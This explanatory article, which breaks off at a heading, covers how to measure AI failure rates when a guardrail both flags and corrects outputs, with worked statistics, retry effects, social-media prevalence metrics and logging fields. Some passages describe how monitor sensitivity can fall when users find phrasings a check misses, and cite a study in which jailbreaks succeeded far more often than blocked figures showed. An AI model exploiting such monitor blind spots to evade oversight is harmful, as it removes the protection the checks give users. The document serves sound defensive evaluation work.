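# Measuring AI Failures When the Same Safety Check Also Corrects Them

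## What happens to the numbers when a check also corrects

Many AI systems run checks, meaning tests of a model's output or action. A check can be done by a fixed rule, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a second language model or a person. When a check flags something, the system can record it and also make a correction. It can block the output, rewrite it, ask the model to try again or, during training, adjust the model to make such outputs rarer.

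The check also leaves a log, which is an easy and tempting source for claims about the model. A 40% drop in flags since the last version may mean that the new version is better, but the number of flags depends on how often the model fails, how well the check identifies failures and, once corrected outputs replace the originals, the correction itself.

Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a tutorial from a maker of monitoring tools, builds a customer-support chatbot with a filter that searches each reply for signs that the bot has leaked its hidden instructions. If the filter finds a match, the user gets a stock refusal instead. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar feature in Amazon's cloud service, which lets customers either replace harmful content with a set message or mask it. To anyone who later reads only the delivered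 conversations, the bot will seem never to leak what the filter looks for.

With a coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer, the correction can also affect what the model does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier in this mode blocks commands that look dangerous and the agent receives the denial with a reason, so that it can try another way. The next command in the log is then partly a result of the check.

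Test harnesses, the programs that run a model through a benchmark and score it, sometimes also let the model correct a wrong answer. The agent in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gets a single attempt unless the tester asks for more. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in which a model that fails the first time receives the test errors and a request to fix its code. The headline figure is the pass rate after the second attempt. In a sample report from July 2024, included in a copy of the benchmark's notes at git.joshthomas.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 57.1% of the exercises after one try and 77.4% after two. Its failure rate was therefore 42.9% before correction and 22.6% after. This harness reports results for both attempts, but a log of final answers alone would show only the lower failure rate.

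### The rates and how they fit together

The *raw failure rate* is the share of outputs or actions that are failures before any correction. It depends on the model and the requests people send it.

Two further rates describe the check. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags. Many sources call this recall, and one minus the sensitivity is the false negative rate. Its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. (Papers that borrow from medicine often give the specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

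The other three numbers depend on both the model and the check. The *flag rate* is the share of all outputs that the check flags, rightly or wrongly. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. The *residual failure rate* is the share of failures among the outputs the check lets through.

Write p for the raw failure rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Then:

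- flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)
- precision = s × p ÷ flag rate
- residual failure rate = (1 − s) × p ÷ (1 − flag rate)

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are failures. The check, with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, flags 400 of the failures and 95 of the 9,500 acceptable outputs. That makes 495 flags, a flag rate of 4.95%, with a precision of about 81%. The other 9,505 outputs pass, and 100 of those are failures, so the residual failure rate is 1.05%.

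The flag rate of 4.95% is very close to the true failure rate of 5% only because the check's errors happen to nearly cancel, with 100 missed failures and 95 false alarms. The same thing happened with a real check in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for security holes in skills, the add-on packages that extend an AI agent. Its detector had 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. It flagged 26.1% of skills, and correcting for both kinds of error gave an estimate of 26.5%. If a different share of skills had been vulnerable, the same detector's flag rate would have been far from the true share.

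The cancellation fails badly when failures are rare, because false alarms come from the large pool of acceptable outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the labelling model wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand. Even at that low error rate, about half of the items the model flags are acceptable.

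A precision figure from a benchmark doesn't apply to a live product where a different share of messages deserves blocking. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. In its best configuration, the filter had 95.3% sensitivity, a 3.6% false positive rate and 96.3% precision on a test set where roughly half of the messages deserved blocking. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, precision would drop to about 58% in traffic where 5% of messages deserve blocking, and to about 21% where 1% do.

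### When the system retries until something passes

Suppose the system regenerates every flagged output among the 10,000 until it passes. Every user now gets an answer, and the final log shows no failures because every answer in it passed the check. If regenerated outputs fail as often as first attempts, the delivered answers have the same failure rate as the 9,505 that passed the first time. That rate is about 1.05%, or 105 failures in 10,000 answers.

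Suppose instead that the 500 failures come from 500 questions the model always gets wrong, and that the check has a separate 20% chance of missing each wrong answer. The system will retry each question until the check misses a wrong answer, which takes five tries on average, and then deliver that answer. All 500 users get a wrong answer, so the delivered failure rate is 5%, the same as with no check, but the final log still shows zero failures.

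The rate can also be lower than 1.05%, but only slightly. If telling the model why it was flagged made every retry succeed, the 100 failures that the check missed the first time would still go out, for a rate of 1%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and a limit on retries keeps the bad case from going on forever. A log that keeps only the final answers can't show where a given system falls.

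### One reading, two explanations

A team that keeps its flags has more information than a team that keeps only final answers, but it still can't infer the model's behaviour from them. Suppose the flag rate falls from 4.95% to 2.95%, a drop of 40%. The model may have improved, so that its raw failure rate is now about 2.5%. Or the model may be unchanged and the check may have got worse, with its sensitivity down from 80% to 40%.

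| | Before | The model improved | The check got worse |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Raw failure rate | 5% | about 2.5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Flag rate | 4.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| Precision | 81% | 67% | 68% |
| Residual failure rate | 1.05% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

For users these are opposite developments. If the model improved, the failures reaching them have halved. If the check got worse, they have tripled.

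Reviewing the flagged outputs would do little to show whether the model improved or the check got worse. As the precision row shows, reviewers would find about two thirds of the flags right in both cases, and sampling noise would hide the gap between 67% and 68%. Reviewing more flags wouldn't help much, because the difference lies in the 9,705 outputs that the check passed. Those would include about 50 failures if the model improved and 300 if the check got worse.

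There are ordinary ways for sensitivity to fall while nobody touches the model. Users may start writing in another language, or find phrasings that the check doesn't recognise. The team may also loosen the check on purpose. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a practitioners' guide, notes that teams treat a blocked good answer as a bug, and that they watch how often their rules fire in order to keep them conservative. A missed failure annoys nobody at the moment it happens, so the pressure runs mostly one way. (A looser check would usually have a lower false positive rate too, which pulls the flag rate down further.)

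Could arithmetic undo the damage? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns the flag-rate formula around:

- raw failure rate = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Lee and colleagues count correct answers, whereas the formula above counts failures, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version. With the original figures, the formula gives (0.0495 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), which is 5%, the correct rate. With the new flag rate of 2.95% and the old sensitivity, it gives about 2.5% whichever explanation is true. If the check got worse, that is half the real rate. The correction is sound as long as s and f are current, which requires someone to label examples by hand, including failures that the check missed. Lee and colleagues use a calibration set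 that both people and the judging model have scored.

The correction formula fails when the flag rate is zero, because it then returns zero or less whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic gate meant to catch bad conversations. The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

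The gate was silent because nobody had connected it to the scores from the language model that rated quality. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded test. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. Zhang and colleagues built their conversations to be difficult, so the number of defects is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would experience, but this limitation doesn't affect the point about the silent gate.

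A check can also record zero corrections because the model does too little to trigger it. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), language models managed traffic between servers while fixed rules corrected any plan that went too far. The rules fired on 1.63% of all steps, and on 5.2% of steps for one very small model. They never fired for the large models with perfect results or for Granite 4.0 350M, a tiny model that the paper describes as inert. The correction rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish the inert model from the best ones.

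People still treat flag rates as evidence of how well a check works. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10% of coding sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial from auto mode's classifier. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work" without getting in the way of legitimate tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) repeats the figure and the inference.

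The inference is weak because false alarms alone could produce the 10% figure. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per action on its own employees' traffic. If that rate held at Gusto and the errors were independent, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Some denials may still have been correct, since one Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the ones he had run into made sense. His remark is a small piece of evidence about precision, but it bears on the claim more directly than the 10% does.

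### What people want to know

Much of the confusion comes from asking one number to stand for three things.

The raw failure rate measures how the model behaves. Anyone choosing between two versions of a model, or planning to use the model without the check, needs this rate. Sensitivity and the false positive rate measure how well the check works, and the team that maintains the check needs both. The residual failure rate, or the failure rate of the delivered answers if the system retries, measures most of what users receive. A full account should also count the good answers that the check blocked. In the 10,000-output example, the check blocked acceptable answers for 95 users.

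The residual rate and the underlying fault rate can move separately, since a better check lowers the residual rate without changing the model. *FIRE* (2026), which describes guardrails around large-scale experiments connected to production systems, compares the burden from failures before, during and after the guardrails were introduced, and explicitly presents the result as containment. It doesn't claim that the underlying fault rate fell, because the guardrails don't stop faulty behaviour from arising. Pal and colleagues are similarly careful in monitoring the Uber filter. They use its allow and block rates to find cases worth investigating, but insist that error rates come from examples with known labels or from independently judged samples.

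Tool makers distinguish checks that intervene from checks that only measure, which seems as if it should solve this problem. Arize separates a *guardrail*, which sits in the path of the request and can block or rewrite it, from an *evaluator*, which runs afterwards to measure quality and never blocks. hamel.dev makes the same distinction, adding that a guardrail may also have the model regenerate its response, while an evaluator's results go to dashboards and regression tests. Comet, another vendor, sorts its features into blocking and non-blocking ones.

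The software makes it easy to use one program both to measure failures and to correct them. According to the Weights & Biases documentation, the company's product stores every guardrail result automatically, so guardrails "also function as monitors" with no extra setup. Weights & Biases' *Scorers as guardrails* shows how to reuse scoring code from offline experiments to block live responses. In the library that Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* documents, a failed validation triggers both a log entry and a corrective action. The action can be to ask the model again, repair the output, filter part of it out, return nothing or raise an error. The "noop" option instead logs the failure and leaves the output unchanged.

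hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* supports this use for evaluators that are fast and cheap enough and whose mistakes the product can tolerate. But the checks that qualify are a skewed selection. According to the same guide, most guardrails have a very low false positive rate, because blocking good answers drives users away. A low false positive rate usually means lower sensitivity. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second look at flagged actions cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of 52 real ones. That may well be the right trade for a tool that people work with all day, but it makes the check a poor instrument for counting failures.

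A separate evaluator doesn't automatically fix the problem either. If it scores only answers that have already passed through the guardrail, it measures what users receive but not the model's own behaviour.

There are four main ways around this. A team can count the failures that get through by having people or a careful grader label a random sample of what users see. It can record what the model did before the check acted, and keep that record separate from the corrected result. It can use random release, which means letting flagged cases through at random, with a known probability, to see what happens. Or it can score the model with a held-out grader, whose verdicts never reach the model or trigger a correction.

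## Measuring the failures that reach users

Since at least 2017, social media companies have measured the failures that get past their checks. They take a random sample of what people saw, have reviewers label it, and report the share that broke the rules, called the *prevalence* of violating content. People rather than a model write the posts, but the measurement problem is the same, because a removed post disappears from the site just as a blocked answer disappears from a chat. For a chatbot whose answers each have one reader, prevalence is the failure rate of the delivered answers.

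The argument for prevalence is that content does harm when people see it. A threat frightens nobody if a filter deletes it before anyone opens it, but it may reach a million people if the filter misses it. Kantor explains in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook counts views instead of posts for this reason, since some posts go viral almost at once while others stay online for a long time with only a handful of readers.

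Prevalence also reflects every kind of correction. Rosen, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, points out that removal is only one of Facebook's tools. When its systems flag a post as likely hate speech but not with enough certainty to delete it, the company can show the post to fewer people, or stop recommending groups and pages that regularly publish such material. These measures don't show up in a count of removals, but if they work, a sample of views will contain less hate speech. Because reviewers label a random sample and not just the flagged posts, they also find hate speech that every tool missed.

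A measure of the failures that reach users is probably the best number for deciding whether a product is safe enough to use as it stands, with its checks running.

### What the proactive rate misses

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes prevalence alongside a more impressive-sounding figure, the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines this as the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Content that nobody detected is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

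Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules. Meta's systems find 97 of them, users report three more, and Meta removes all 100. The proactive rate is 97%, but 900 of the posts are still up.

Meta acknowledges that the proactive rate leaves out undetected violations and can change even when the technology hasn't. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link and the systems already recognise the link, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards. It can also fall because users have become better at reporting.

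Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to over 97% by the time Rosen wrote. Rosen was answering press reports, based on leaked documents, that Facebook's technology was inadequate and that the company had misrepresented its progress. Rosen replied that prevalence, not the proactive rate, measures what Facebook misses, and so conceded much of the criticism as it applied to the proactive rate.

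Kantor gave the first prevalence figure for hate speech, which was 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September 2020, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Rosen put it at 0.05% three quarters later. In July 2026 Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that the figure was roughly 0.02%, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). (The article calls this a share of content, but Meta's measure counts views.)

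Types of content with a higher proactive rate don't necessarily have a lower prevalence either. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* gives both figures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021. Violent and graphic content had a proactive rate of 99.5% and a prevalence of 0.03% to 0.04%. Hate speech had a lower proactive rate, 95.9%, but also a lower prevalence, 0.02% to 0.03%.

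According to the same document, at least two people label every item sampled for Meta's prevalence figures, and a third settles disagreements. The samples come from parts of the two sites that account for more than 90% of views, and they don't cover every language. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta gives only an upper limit. The accounting firm EY examined the figures for that quarter and concluded that they were fairly stated, but gave no opinion on whether reviewers had applied the rules correctly.

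### When the rules or the reviewers change

YouTube's version of prevalence is the Violative View Rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* defines it as the estimated share of video views, excluding spam, that go to videos breaking the site's rules. As at Meta, reviewers judge a sample of views. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16% to 0.18%. The NZ Herald reported at the time that it had been 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017.

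Later that year the statistician Arnold Barnett reviewed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) and called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Google commissioned and paid for the review, and Barnett worked from company documents, interviews with its data scientists and illustrative summary data. His verdict is decent evidence that YouTube samples views and calculates the rate properly, but much weaker evidence that its reviewers label videos correctly, since that wasn't the subject of the review.

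Even with a sound method, a measured rate can rise for reasons unrelated to what people are watching. In early 2025 YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says that this slightly increased the Violative View Rate. Some previously acceptable videos now counted as violations, so the same viewing produced a higher rate.

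Changes in labelling have the same effect. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same explanation for most of the increases in several categories one quarter earlier. If the retrained reviewers are right, the older figures were too low. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the numbers again.

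Some changes in the measured rates reflect changes in what people see. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 because language models closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both sites, which Meta attributes to world events. Without the company's explanations, outsiders could not tell whether a change came from a better check, a worse news cycle or a retrained reviewer.

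Facebook's hate speech figures were not all measured under the same rules. In January 2025 Meta dropped some of its restrictions on what people may say about topics such as immigration and gender. Some of the decrease from 0.10% in 2020 to 0.02% in 2026 may therefore come from posts that Meta no longer counts as hate speech.

### Sampling when violations are rare

At a prevalence of 0.02%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain two violations on average, but could easily contain none or four. To get a usable daily figure, a team needs either very large samples or a way to sample more heavily where violations are likely without biasing the estimate.

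Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does the second. The population is every item that at least one person saw on a given day. For each item, C is the number of views it received that day, and Y is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The number they want is:

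- prevalence = sum of C × Y over all items ÷ sum of C over all items

Nobody can label every item, so the system draws a sample. It gives each item a weight that depends on its views and on a risk score, s, from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement:

- w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk affect selection. With both at zero, every item has about the same chance of selection. With ν at 1 and γ at zero, an item's chance is proportional to its views. With both at 1, popular and risky items are selected most often. The small positive number ε keeps items with very low scores in the draw. Items that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median. An item's probability of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

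A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations. The estimator undoes this by dividing each item's contribution by its probability of selection:

- estimated prevalence = sum of (C × Y ÷ p) over the sample ÷ sum of (C ÷ p) over the sample

Statisticians call this a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, after a 1943 paper. An item that was nine times as likely to come up counts for a ninth as much. (Random release relies on the same division by a known probability.)

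Suppose 1,000 items received 10 views each, and the enforcement models gave 100 of them a risk score of 0.9 and the other 900 a score of 0.1. With ν and γ at 1 and ε small enough to ignore, each high-risk item has a weight of 9 and each low-risk item a weight of 1. The weights total 1,800, so p is 1/200 for a high-risk item and 1/1,800 for a low-risk one. On average, half the draws will be high-risk items, although they are only a tenth of the population.

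Suppose a sample of 100 draws contains 50 high-risk items, 20 of which break the policy, and 50 low-risk items, one of which breaks it.

| | High-risk items | Low-risk items | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Draws | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Violations | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| C ÷ p for each draw | 2,000 | 18,000 | |
| Top of the fraction | 40,000 | 18,000 | 58,000 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

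The raw share of violations in the sample is 21%, but the estimated prevalence is 58,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 5.8%.

The single low-risk violation accounts for almost a third of that estimate. Without it the estimate would have been 4.0%, and with a second one like it, 7.6%. Pinterest therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each figure on its internal dashboards, calculated from how much the weighted contributions vary. In this example the interval runs from 1.8% to 9.8%, which is too wide to be very useful. In the examples Dobi and colleagues give, the real system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, which is enough to detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level.

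When Pinterest used the risk scores in sampling, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in three policy areas as when it sampled by views alone, so each label provided more information.

Sampling can rely on the enforcement models' scores, even though the purpose is to find what those models missed, because the scores affect only an item's chance of selection. If the scores are poor, more violations will turn up among low-risk items with large weights, which widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

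A language model separate from the enforcement models labels each day's sample, using a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. Before a new metric goes live, the model has to reach a minimum standard on expert-labelled examples. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on new expert-labelled examples to catch drift. On such examples, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of Pinterest's human reviewers. The team also keeps versions of its policies and prompts and periodically relabels old samples under new rules, which addresses the problem that YouTube's gambling change illustrates.

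### Correcting for labelling errors

The Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section also works on labels, but here s and f are the sensitivity and false positive rate of the labeller, not of the check that blocks content. Suppose the labeller marks 2.0% of views as violating and has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The corrected prevalence is (0.020 − 0.010) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%.

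The calculation can be checked in reverse. Of 10,000 views, about 112 are violations, and the labeller correctly marks 101 of them. It also wrongly marks about 99 of the other 9,888. That makes 200 marked views, or the measured 2.0%, and almost half of them are mistakes.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f, the false positive rate. If f were 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected prevalence would be 1.7%, and if f were 1.5%, it would be 0.6%. A validation set with 1,000 acceptable items can barely distinguish these cases, since a labeller with a 1% false positive rate would make about ten mistakes on it, give or take six. Dobi and colleagues say that the confidence interval for a corrected figure should include this uncertainty as well as the sampling error.

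Pinterest leaves its main figure uncorrected and watches s and f for changes. The uncorrected figure is reasonable for spotting trends, but it understates real changes. In the example above, if true prevalence halved from 1.1% to about 0.6%, the measured figure would fall only from 2.0% to 1.5%. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, label quality and shifts in the mix of topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Labelling more items would reduce the sampling error but not the variation caused by poor labels.

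The difficulty is greater at the 0.02% prevalence Meta reports for hate speech. Suppose each reviewer wrongly marked 1% of acceptable posts as hate speech, and their mistakes were independent. Two reviewers and a tiebreaker would then produce a false positive about 0.03% of the time, which is more than the entire reported prevalence. Most posts are plainly harmless, so reviewers presumably do far better than that on the average viewed post. But for 0.02% to be close to the truth, the combined false positive rate has to be well below 0.01%, or missed violations have to offset the false positives.

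### Small percentages and large counts

Critics of prevalence say that it makes a vast amount of harm look trivial. Andre Oboler, who runs Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute, has converted Meta's percentage into a count. According to the institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material about 577,000 times a year, or nearly six times each. The institute puts the worldwide total at 5.8 billion views a year, but its own rate of five to six views per person would give 15 to 18 billion for 3 billion users.

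According to the legal magazine LSJ, Oboler told the royal commission that one violation in 10,000 views is like a road system with one incident for every 10,000 metres a person travels.

When YouTube launched its own rate, it declined to say how many times people had watched violating videos, replying that a percentage puts them in proportion to everything else on the site. That is a good reason to use a percentage when judging enforcement over time. If a site's audience doubles and its checks work as well as before, the count of violating views doubles although the typical user is no worse off. But it isn't a reason to withhold the count, which anyone could work out from the percentage and the total number of views.

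An average also doesn't show how views are distributed among users. Six views per person could mean that everyone sees six hateful posts a year, or that one person in a hundred sees 600. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of each day's users who saw at least one violation, but they leave the details to future work. Pinterest can already use a single sample to break its figure down by country, part of the site and age of the content.

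Meta has no equivalent breakdown of hateful posts by the group they target. Good told the commission that he had no prevalence figure for antisemitic content, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Social media platforms on the stand*. Abuse of Jewish users could rise sharply without changing the overall figure, because posts about any one small group are a tiny part of what everyone sees.

A similar gap weakens Meta's reply to a watchdog, which reported that threats against US lawmakers had spiked after Meta relaxed its rules. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Even if that is right, Meta counts violence and incitement separately, and a few hundred politicians could receive many more threats without visibly changing the prevalence across a site with billions of users.

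### What nobody saw

The population excludes content that the check removes before anyone sees it. Such an item has zero views, so it adds nothing to either sum in Pinterest's formula. At YouTube, this applies to most removed videos. As of March 2025, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* listed about 9.5 million removed videos for one quarter, 54.88% of which had no views. The share was higher between late 2017 and the end of 2019, ranging from 64.7% to 80.5%.

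Leaving these videos out is correct when measuring harm to users. But prevalence then doesn't measure how much the result depends on the check. It also doesn't count content removed by mistake, so a company could bring prevalence to zero by deleting everything. Meta now also publishes the precision of its removals, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

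Events at Meta since January 2025 show how hard it is to infer from prevalence what the check was doing. That month the company stopped searching automatically for most kinds of hate speech and began to rely mainly on users' reports. Information Age's *meta tiktok grilled at antisemitism royal commission* reports that Facebook acted on 5.8 million hate speech items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. Meta maintains that prevalence stayed low throughout.

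The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues that this should be impossible unless Meta had been removing huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or its prevalence measure is faulty. But the rules also became looser that month, so some of the missing 4.6 million items may no longer be violations. Prevalence also measures views, not the number of items. If 3 billion people each see 100 items a day, Facebook has 27 trillion views in a quarter. To raise prevalence by even 0.01 percentage points, the 4.6 million items would have needed almost 600 extra views each, which they may or may not have got. Good told the commission that he didn't know why the number had fallen and didn't want to speculate.

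With AI systems, the same blind spot can hide a very large difference between two models. Suppose one chatbot fails in 0.1% of its answers and has no check. A second fails in 5%, but its check blocks 98% of the failures and nothing else. For every 100,000 answers each chatbot generates, 100 failures reach users, so prevalence is about 0.1% for both.

If users then find a phrasing that the check doesn't recognise, or a customer runs the second model without the check, that model's failures can become up to 50 times as common, while the first model's failure rate stays the same. A sample of delivered answers doesn't reveal this risk, however large or carefully labelled it is. If the second chatbot's team kept the 4,900 answers that the check blocked, it could see the risk there.

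## Recording what the model did before the check acted

One reason to count a blocked answer as a failure, even though it harms no user, is that the model wrote the same bad answer it would have written without the check. Only the check keeps such failures from users, as with the chatbot that failed in 5% of its answers. A good check also blocks far more failures than it lets through, so counting the blocked ones can give an earlier warning that a model has got worse.

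Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured how much a check can hide. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on ordinary, harmless instructions. They tried two standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing, before and after the extra training. They scored the model's own answers, then scored them again after a monitor had replaced every flagged answer with a refusal.

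| Attacks that got a harmful answer | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Model alone | 5.8% | 50.0% |
| Model with blocking | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Anyone who saw only the figures with blocking would report a rise of about two percentage points, when the model's own failure rate had risen by 44 points. They also couldn't have calculated the model's own rate from those figures, because the monitor stopped about 64% of the harmful answers before the model's extra training and about 92% afterwards. Applying the old 64% to the new 4.2% would give a raw failure rate of about 12%, a quarter of the real one. Guan and colleagues also used attacks that nobody had adapted to the monitor, so an attacker who worked on getting past it might succeed much more often than 4.2% of the time.

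Counting blocked outputs as failures makes less sense for some designs, such as systems in which the model writes several rough drafts and a check picks a good one. The check is expected to reject drafts in such a system, so a high raw failure rate isn't alarming in itself. The rate still shows how much the system depends on its check.

### What to log

For every output that the check examines, the log needs eight things.

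| Field | What it is for |
| :-- | :-- |
| Original output | Judging what the model did, and running other checks on it later |
| The check's score | Working out the flag rate at a different threshold |
| The check's version | Separating a change in the check from a change in the model |
| The threshold | Separating a change in strictness from a change in the model |
| Action taken | Telling a block from a rewrite, a retry or no action |
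| Attempt number | Separating first attempts from retries |
| Request identifier | Joining all the attempts at one request |
| Final output | Judging what the user received |

With these fields, a team whose flags have dropped by 40% can run the old and new versions of the check on the same stored outputs, without labelling them. If the new version flags far fewer, the check has changed. Somebody still has to read a sample to learn whether users have found phrasings that both versions miss.

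The version matters most when someone else controls it. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* says that the company's guardrail service currently uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, and that Cloudflare may update the underlying model. A customer's flag rate could then shift overnight even if the customer changed neither its model nor its settings.

Common logging tools leave out several of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and it uses the term "span" for the record of one step. The main table in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers model calls, has fields for the model's name, its settings and the amount of text it processed, but none for an attempt number or a check's verdict. Recording the output text is optional. The standard is still changing, and according to OpenTelemetry's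 *Gen AI*, the AI fields have moved to their own repository. Microsoft has added a span for guardrails to its own OpenTelemetry package and recommends attaching it to the span of the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects, which keeps the verdict next to the output it concerns.

Even if a log has an output field, that field may not contain what the model wrote. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* documents NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding checks to AI applications. In the newer of its two engines, the span for the whole request has an output field, but on a blocked request this field contains the refusal message. The model's own text is recorded on a separate span, and only if the operator has turned on content capture. If a team exported the request-level field for the 495 flagged outputs in the 10,000-output example, it would get 495 refusal messages and none of the text it needed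 to review. NVIDIA also lists no score, threshold or version among the fields for a check.

Content capture is off by default because prompts and answers can contain sensitive data. Pal and colleagues describe a compromise at Uber, where routine records hold identifiers and totals, including the policy version and the final outcome, but no conversation text. The company keeps text only for a sample, removes or minimises the sensitive parts, restricts access to the text and deletes it after a set period. A sample is enough to estimate failure rates if it is random and includes both flagged and passed outputs. Redaction needs some care because it can remove the evidence of a failure, such as a leaked phone number.

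### Counting attempts and requests separately

Retries cause the same confusion in ordinary network software. gRPC is an open-source system that lets one program ask another, often on a different machine, to do something. If an attempt fails, gRPC can try again without reporting the failure to the program that made the request. gRPC's *OpenTelemetry Metrics* therefore lists separate measurements for the *call*, which is the program's request, and for each *attempt* to complete it. Both include a status, so an engineer can compute an error rate from either. If the first attempt at every call fails and the second succeeds, the error rate is 50% per attempt and 0% per call.

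Whoever retries a call has to count the attempts. Tibrewal, Reyes and colleagues note in gRPC's design document that the calling side can tell which attempts belong to one call, while the receiving side does not distinguish attempts from calls. A company that provides a model is in a similar position to the receiving side if its customers retry flagged answers, since each retry may look like a new request. General-purpose tools can also lose the distinction between calls and attempts. OpenTelemetry has an equivalent for gRPC's call duration but none for its attempt measurements, and it defines no span for a single attempt.

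Averages of retry counts can also mislead. gRPC's retry measurement, which is experimental and off by default, leaves out calls with no retries, so its average can look high even if retries are rare.

The two kinds of count can differ just as much for an AI system. The table gives both for the earlier example in which a system answers 10,000 requests and regenerates each flagged answer until it passes.

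| | Retries fail as often as first attempts | The same 500 questions always fail |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| First attempts that fail | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| All attempts | 10,521 | 12,096 |
| All attempts that fail | 526 (5%) | 2,500 (21%) |
| Retries per request flagged at first | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| Failures delivered to users | 105 (1.05%) | 500 (5%) |

The raw failure rate is the failure rate on first attempts, because the check has not yet corrected anything. The 21% in the right-hand column depends partly on the retry rule. Limiting each question to three attempts would cut it to about 11% with the same model and the same check.

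A team can calculate retries per flagged request without labelling anything. A value near 4 suggests that the model keeps failing the same questions until the check misses a wrong answer. It could also mean that the check keeps rejecting good answers to the same questions, but reading a few of the rejected answers would show which is happening.

### Observe-only mode

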